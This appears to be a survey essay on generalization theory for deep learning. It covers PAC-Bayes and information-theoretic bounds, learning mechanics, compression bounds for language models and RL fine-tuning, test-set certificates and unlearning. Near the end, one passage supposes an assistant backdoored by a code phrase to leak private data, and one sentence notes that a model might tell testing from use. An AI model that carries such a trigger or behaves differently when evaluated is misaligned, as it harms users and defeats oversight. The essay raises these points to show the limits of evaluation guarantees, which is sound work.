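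In *Limitations of Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Gradient Descent Methods*, Haghifam, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2022) asked whether information-theoretic bounds could explain the same success. They proved that the average gap is at most LR√(8·CMI/n), and that nobody can improve this bound for all algorithms by more than a constant factor. They then built a problem where gradient descent generalizes well but the bound is useless.

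Each example in that problem is a string of random bits, long enough that some positions are zero in every training example. For ten examples, the construction uses 153,600 positions, and about 150 of them will be zero throughout. Gradient descent on this loss moves the corresponding weights by a distinctive amount, so anyone who reads the final weights can list these positions. An example with a 1 in any of them can't have been in the training set. The unused member of each pair almost always has such a 1, so a reader of the weights can work out nearly every coin flip. The CMI therefore grows in proportion to n, and the bound doesn't shrink as n grows, although the true gap falls as 1/√n.

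A common remedy is to add random noise to the final weights and bound the noisy version. Haghifam and colleagues proved that this fails too. Weak noise leaves the list readable, and noise strong enough to hide the list changes the loss too much, because the noise accumulates over an enormous number of positions. No noise level works, even one chosen with full knowledge of the data source. The classical PAC-Bayes bound and a newer conditional version fail on the same construction.

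They say this casts some doubt on using such noise in deep learning. But the theorem covers noise of equal strength in every direction, whereas Dziugaite and Roy tuned the noise for each weight separately in 2017.

*Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), which Roy co-wrote, extended the CMI result from gradient descent to every accurate learning algorithm. The best algorithms need about 1/ε² examples to come within ε of the lowest possible risk. The paper constructs a convex problem where every algorithm that accurate must, for some data source, have a CMI of at least order 1/ε². For an algorithm that uses data as efficiently as possible, CMI therefore grows in proportion to the number of examples, n, which makes the bound vacuous.

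In their problem, an accurate model must line up with the average of the data source. The algorithm can learn that average only from its training examples, so the model also lines up with those examples, which is detectable with enough dimensions. Attias and colleagues designed a program that uses the model and knowledge of the data source to test whether a given example was in the training set. It identifies a constant fraction of the training examples and rarely mistakes a new example for one of them, so good learning requires memorization in this problem. An algorithm with far more data than it needs can get a useful bound by training on a random subset, but it wastes the rest.

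These results count against Wilson's claim if it means that PAC-Bayes explains generalization wherever it occurs. Stability explains gradient descent in the same setting, so the results don't show that learning theory as a whole has failed. Nor do they show that information-based bounds always fail. Haghifam and colleagues point out that CMI gives optimal bounds for some classification problems, and that related bounds are nonvacuous for real networks trained with a noisy variant of SGD.

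### A mechanics of training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, want a theory that predicts what happens during training. They call it learning mechanics, after mechanics in physics. Most of the work they have in mind aims to predict average behaviour accurately, not to prove guarantees for the worst case. They cite simplified networks that can be solved exactly, the behaviour of infinitely wide networks, and regularities across many architectures and datasets as evidence that such a theory is emerging.

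One of their best examples concerns sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss around the current weights. Suppose gradient descent with step size η moves along a bowl of curvature s. Each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηs. If s is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so every step overshoots and lands further away on the other side. For a step size of 0.02, the threshold is 100. When experimenters train real networks on all the data at every step, the sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η and stays there. Later theory explains why training doesn't diverge. The oscillations push the weights towards flatter regions.

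Learning mechanics also has practical results, including one that has been more useful to engineers than most generalization bounds. Theorists worked out how a network's settings should change with its width, which made it possible to tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

But the sharpness law predicts how training proceeds, and doesn't imply low risk. Simon and colleagues list the link between curvature and generalization among their open problems, and acknowledge that no theory can reliably predict the exponents of scaling laws from the data and the architecture. They regard the statistical approach as complementary to theirs. They agree with Wilson that a bias towards simple functions is an important principle, but reply that somebody still has to work out how training produces it.

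### Where the views part

Much of the dispute is about what an explanation has to do. For Roy, it must validly derive a low risk. Wilson emphasizes a general principle that covers many kinds of model, and Simon and colleagues emphasize correct predictions about measurable quantities. Work can achieve one of these aims without achieving the others. The 2017 bound limits the risk but doesn't explain how SGD behaves, while Simon and colleagues study that behaviour directly but can't yet derive the risk from it. Dziugaite and Roy also wanted to explain SGD's behaviour, so the two programmes are closer on this point than their methods suggest.

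The views also differ on numerical tightness. Learning mechanics is stricter than Roy in one respect, because a predicted sharpness five times too high would be wrong, while a bound five times too high is still a true theorem. But the bound comes with a stated probability of failure, unlike a prediction that has only matched past experiments. The findings of Picard-Weibel and colleagues weaken the case for treating tightness as the goal. A bound can be tight because the prior already contained a well-trained network, and then most of what needed explaining happened before the theorem was applied. This is compatible with Roy's claim that explaining through bounds requires nonvacuous ones, but it means that a tight bound should count as an explanation only if someone can also say why the prior suits the data.

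Everyone in the debate relies on simple problems, but positive and negative results carry over to real networks differently. A single counterexample, however artificial, refutes the claim that a method always works, but it can't show that the method fails on a particular network trained on photographs. The negative results of Nagarajan and Kolter, and those of Roy and his co-authors, are counterexamples of this kind. In the convex constructions, even the data source is chosen to make the bound fail. A positive result for a linear or infinitely wide network may not hold for real networks. For example, infinitely wide networks in one well-studied limit don't learn new internal features, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge. They rely on experiments to check which results hold in realistic networks.

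If bounds succeed on real networks but fail on constructed problems, the difference must lie partly in the data. Roy and Dziugaite pursue this possibility in later work on data complexity, and Simon and colleagues list a theory of natural data second among ten open problems.

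## What guarantees can offer large models and trustworthy systems

Roy's work on data complexity is directly relevant to large models. In their seminar slides, Dziugaite and Roy note that scaling laws predict performance "across wide ranges of data and model sizes", and they ask what can be learned about the data from those laws. Roy presented the same project at IPAM, a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, in *Size of Teachers as Measure of Data Complexity* (2024). On his home page, Roy says he studies the principles behind "prediction, inference, and decision making under uncertainty", and he lists online learning, where data arrive one at a time, among his group's recent interests. Neither the slides nor the talk's abstract discusses guarantees as a reason to trust AI systems, so any conclusions about trust drawn from this research are inferences rather than Roy's own claims.

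### Small teachers and scaling laws

The project assumes that some small network, called the teacher, does the task well, but nobody has to find it. The network people train, called the student, can be larger. Buzaglo and colleagues showed in 2024 that if a small teacher makes almost no errors, a student drawn at random from all those that fit the training data will probably do well on new data too.

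This follows from counting the possible weight settings. Suppose the teacher has m weights, each of which can take one of Q values. A random draw matches all of them with probability Q^(−m), so a prior that treats all settings as equally likely gives the teacher's behaviour roughly that probability. The complexity term in a PAC-Bayes bound is then about m ln Q. For a perfect teacher with 1,000 weights and 16 possible values for each, this term is about 2,800, which adds a margin of 0.15 with 60,000 examples. A student many times larger gets a similar bound as long as its extra units don't affect the output, though this requirement lowers the probability somewhat.

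Dziugaite and Roy gave a short PAC-Bayes proof of this result and extended it to imperfect teachers. They draw the student from a Gibbs posterior, a distribution that favours networks with low training error without requiring a perfect fit. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

risk(student) ≤ risk(teacher) + √( (m ln Q + ln(1/δ)) / n )

The bound holds for the teacher with the best balance of risk and size. As the data grow, the second term shrinks, so a larger and more accurate teacher becomes the best choice.

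The link to scaling laws comes from a sharper version of the bound, ε + √(ε·C(ε)/n), leaving out constants and logarithms. Here C(ε) is the size of the smallest teacher whose risk is within ε of the lowest possible. If C(ε) grows as 1/ε^p, the two terms are equal when ε^(p+1) = 1/n, which gives the rate n^(−1/(p+1)). The slides plot p = 9, where the bound falls as n^(−0.1). Halving the bound then takes about a thousand times as much data, and the best teacher's size grows almost in proportion to the data.

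In the 2024 abstract, Roy said that comparing these rates with measured scaling laws makes it possible to "estimate" the complexity of standard benchmarks. The abstract of the 2025 paper claims only evidence for lower bounds on that complexity. The reasoning supports this weaker claim better, since a quickly falling error doesn't rule out complex data. Even the lower bound needs an extra assumption. The theorem is about students drawn from a Gibbs posterior, while the measured laws come from networks trained with variants of SGD, so a slowly falling error could be due to the training method instead of the data.

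The result doesn't yet provide a numerical bound for any large model. In the slides' MNIST example, a teacher with 3,167 parameters and a risk of 0.145 gives a bound of 0.374. But that bound assumes the teacher would keep its accuracy with each weight stored in 4 bits, which Dziugaite and Roy "haven't tried". They also list as a limitation that their bounds are tightest when the student is no larger than the teacher, the opposite of the heavily overparameterized case.

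### Bounds for language models

Other researchers have computed numerical bounds for language models by compressing the models. They use the countable-hypothesis bound, which gives a smaller margin when the model has a shorter description. A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. Its top-1 error is the share of tokens for which its first guess is wrong. A more informative loss is bits per token, the average of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the actual token. This loss has no upper limit, so the researchers create one by mixing the model's predictions with a small share of uniform guessing.

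In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) obtained the first nonvacuous bounds for language model pretraining. They treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained versions of OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 design, restricting the training so that everything the models learned could be stored in a few kilobytes. For the version with 124 million parameters, the bound on top-1 error is 96.4%. That is barely better than the 99.99% error of guessing at random from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which is the right comparison. The bound in bits is more clearly informative, at 12.12 compared with 15.62 for guessing. A version with 849 million parameters has similar bounds of 96.5% and 12.01 bits.

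As a control, they shuffled the tokens within each training sequence. The bound on top-1 error became vacuous, so it does depend on structure in the text. But the compression damaged the models. The compressed 124-million-parameter model needs 10.53 bits per token on validation text and often writes ungrammatical sentences. An ordinary one needs 4.35, but its bound of 70.76 is vacuous. Like the 2017 bound for MNIST, the guarantee covers a substitute for the model people would want to use, in this case a much worse one.

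Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, avoided most of that damage by counting tokens instead of documents. Tokens in a document depend on each other, so the standard theorems don't apply, and the paper uses a martingale argument instead. At each position, the argument takes the difference between the model's actual loss and its expected loss given the preceding text. This difference averages zero whatever the earlier tokens were, and Azuma's inequality limits how far the sum of these differences can drift from zero. With up to 1.2 trillion tokens, the margin is small enough that ordinary models only need their weights rounded to a few bits each.

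| Model | Parameters | Data counted as | Bound on top-1 error | Bound in bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, heavily compressed | 124 million | documents | 96.4% | 12.12 |
| GPT-2, rounded weights | 124 million | tokens | 74.8% | 7.61 |
| LLaMA2-7B, rounded weights | 7 billion | tokens | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2-70B, rounded weights | 70 billion | tokens | 58.3% | 6.39 |

In the last two rows, the larger model has a worse bound than the smaller one, and a rough calculation shows why. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes about 140 billion bits, which adds about 20 percentage points to the bound on its top-1 error. LLaMA2-7B takes a tenth as many bits, which adds about 6 points. The larger model makes fewer errors on the data, but the improvement is smaller than this difference of about 14 points.

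These token-level bounds cover less than the document-level ones. They limit a model's loss on new next tokens drawn for the contexts in the sampled text, but not its loss on new contexts, which are what a user provides. Lotfi and colleagues reply that most contexts have many possible continuations, so a model can't do well on the new tokens by memorizing the old ones. They also estimated the bounded quantity for GPT-2 models of several sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This correlation supports the bound's relevance, but they observed it in only one family of models.

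The ranking can also change when the amount of data grows with the model. Finzi and colleagues studied the compute-optimal case, where the number of parameters per token, one of three quantities in their bound, stays constant. The other two, the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights, fall as models get larger, so the bounds improve.

### A bound for reinforcement learning

Developers usually train a language model further after pretraining. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with tests, and training reinforces the successful attempts. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) computed bounds for this stage using Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.

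One obstacle is that the model chooses its tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. Zhu and colleagues used a standard trick to separate out the randomness. Adding a certain kind of random noise to the score of each possible token, then taking the highest total, gives exactly the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the noise and the model. With n prompts and k answers to each, the true accuracy is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no lower than the accuracy on the training prompts minus

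(1 + 1/√k) · √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Here C counts only the bits needed to describe the change from the base model. To keep C small, they first trained a large add-on to the model, then trained a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny one consists of 3,984 numbers, each rounded to one of five levels, so it takes at most about 9,250 bits. It kept 84–97% of the large add-on's accuracy. At 9,250 bits, the guarantee's allowance for the step to new prompts is about 8 percentage points with 456,285 mathematics problems, and under 4 with the 2.5 million prompts in their database task.

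They tested mathematics, programming, general knowledge and translating questions into database queries. In all four, the guaranteed accuracy was 9–51% above the base model's and within 6–11% of the compressed model's measured accuracy. These guarantees are much tighter than the pretraining bounds, mainly because the theorem has to account for so little change.

However, the theorem assumes that the base model was fixed before anyone drew the prompts. Many of the general knowledge questions come from public benchmarks such as MMLU, and if Qwen's developers included them in pretraining, the base model already depends on the data. Zhu and colleagues also point out that deployed models are often orders of magnitude larger, and that nobody has yet shown that the necessary compression works at that scale without losing accuracy.

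### What a test set already certifies

A held-out test set of 10,000 examples certifies a model's error rate to within about 0.012 at 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality. This guarantee holds regardless of the model's size or how it was trained, and it doesn't require compressing the model. This raises the question of what a bound computed from training data adds.

For the reinforcement learning result, Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on 4,096 of the training prompts, with 64 answers to each. If they had kept those prompts out of training, the paper's own formula for a model chosen independently of the evaluation data would have given a margin of about 2.4 percentage points. That would have removed less than 1% of the mathematics problems from training, and the guarantee could have covered the more accurate large add-on instead of the compressed one.

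A training-data bound lets all the labelled examples be used for training, but the bound is loose when there are few of them. With 200 examples, holding out half gives a margin of 0.12, while training on all 200 gives 0.45, even if the model can be described in just 100 bits.

Training-data bounds also have the advantage of holding for every model at once, so developers can choose among models after seeing the results. A test set gives a weaker guarantee when developers use it to choose a model. But if they fix a list of 1,000 models in advance, correcting for the number of candidates raises the margin on 10,000 examples only from 0.012 to 0.022. The problem is more serious when developers repeatedly adjust a model in response to its test score, because the candidates then depend on the test data. Developers can solve that problem by using a fresh test set.

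Training-data bounds are usually the weaker option as certificates, which agrees with the comparison by Picard-Weibel and colleagues, but they can help explain why a model generalizes. A test score of 90% shows that a model generalizes, while a compression bound of 80% also shows that a change describable in about a kilobyte can produce most of that performance. This matters for Roy's project because it aims at explanation, but someone deciding whether to deploy a particular model would learn more from the test set.

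### What low average error leaves open

Both kinds of guarantee limit an average over data from one source. Suppose a medical model has a certified error rate of 1%, and patients with a rare condition make up 1% of the data. The model could be wrong about every one of them. At a specialist clinic where half the patients have the condition, the model's error rate could then be 50%, even though the certificate was correct for the original mix of patients.

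Zhu and colleagues say that their bounds fail under such a change unless labelled data from the new conditions are available. With those data, the compression term disappears from the formula and only a Hoeffding margin remains, so the guarantee is an ordinary one based on a newly collected test set. Their theorem does not cover environments that keep changing, such as live online tools.

The average is also a poor measure of rare failures. If a model fails on none of 10,000 test cases, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. For a service that handles a million requests a day, that rate would mean 300 failures a day. This may be acceptable if the failures are misspelled words, but not if they are dangerous medical advice.

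A related argument is that models with the same test score can behave very differently under attack. Two assistants might behave identically except when a prompt contains a certain code phrase, which makes the second one reveal private data. If the phrase appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, the two error rates differ by at most one in a million, and a test set of 10,000 prompts has only a 1% chance of including it. A compression bound would hardly help tell the assistants apart, since the rule might take only a few hundred extra bits to describe. Yet an attacker who knows the phrase can put it in every prompt. Neither the test-set guarantee nor the compression bound limits how often the second assistant would then leak data, because the attacker's prompts don't come from the original source.

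Nagarajan and Kolter's network for classifying points on two nested spheres had a similar weakness. It did well on average, but anyone who knew the training points could make it misclassify points by moving them to the other sphere.

One reply is that we can choose what to average. These theorems apply to any score with a limited range, and the bound by Zhu and colleagues can use a different score from the one used in training. A developer could therefore bound the rate of harmful answers instead of the rate of wrong ones. This is an advantage, but it requires a reliable way to score harm. The guarantee also assumes that the model behaves in use as it did in the test, which may not be true if the model can tell the two apart.

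The choice of score matters because next-token loss is a poor measure of what users want. In the token-level study, the chat versions of LLaMA2 had worse bounds than the originals because dialogue training made them worse at predicting ordinary text. Someone who chose a model by its bound would therefore reject the version designed for conversation. In the earlier paper, Lotfi and colleagues hoped to make language models more trustworthy but cautioned that generalization bounds may not capture problems such as bias.

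### Guarantees with weaker assumptions

*Relaxing the I.I.D. Assumption*, Roy's paper with Bilodeau and Negrea, is about a different kind of guarantee, for prediction with expert advice. In each round, a learner combines the predictions of N experts, which could be N different models, and then sees the correct answer. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single expert.

The Hedge method gives each of N experts a weight that shrinks exponentially with the expert's past losses. If each loss is between 0 and 1, and the learner tunes the method for T rounds, its expected regret is at most √(T ln N / 2). For 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 107, or 0.01 per round. It holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one that an adversary picked in advance. A participant in the discussion of the blog post *guarantee is another word for assumption* (2019) says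 such guarantees come from "fancy counting arguments", with no assumption about how the data arise.

A learner that guards against the worst case can have more regret than necessary when the data are well behaved. If the data are i.i.d. and one expert is clearly the best, a good learner can keep its total regret below a fixed limit however long it plays. Bilodeau, Negrea and Roy study the cases between i.i.d. and worst-case data, where the distribution can change from round to round but only within some set that the learner doesn't know. They prove that Hedge with a preset learning rate is not optimal in these cases, and give a method that achieves the best possible order of regret at every level between the two extremes without being told the level. Roughly, the regret depends on how many experts could be the best under the distributions that actually occur.

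This guarantee still holds after changes that would invalidate a test-set certificate, but it ensures only that the learner does nearly as well as the best expert. If a change in conditions makes all the experts fail, the learner can fail too. The learner also has to find out the right answer after each round, and it can still make one disastrous mistake, because regret depends only on total losses. Bilodeau (2021), in *An Introduction to Theoretical Statistics Research*, warned students that assumptions and guarantees "may not be related to utility in practice".

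Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, for instance because someone has withdrawn consent to the use of their data. Retraining from scratch without those examples would work, but it takes a great deal of computation for a large model. A method that takes less is to continue training on the remaining data with added noise, which gradually erases the difference between the model and a retrained one. *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which Roy wrote with Nazanin Mohammadi Sepahvand, Anvith Thudi and others, analyses how much of this extra training is necessary.

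Earlier analyses assumed that the example to be removed had as much influence as any example could. The 2025 paper measures influence separately for each example, so an ordinary photograph among thousands of similar ones takes less work to unlearn than an unusual one. When noise is added during training, the theorem limits how far the distribution of unlearned models can be from that of models retrained without the example. Standard fine-tuning without added noise showed the same pattern in experiments, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

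This guarantee compares two ways of producing a model, so unlike a bound on risk, it doesn't depend on the inputs the model later receives. This makes it useful for questions such as whether a company has honoured a request to delete data. It doesn't establish that the resulting model is accurate or safe. If a developer removes one document with instructions for making a weapon, a model retrained without it might still have learned the same facts from other documents, and the unlearned model would then retain them too.
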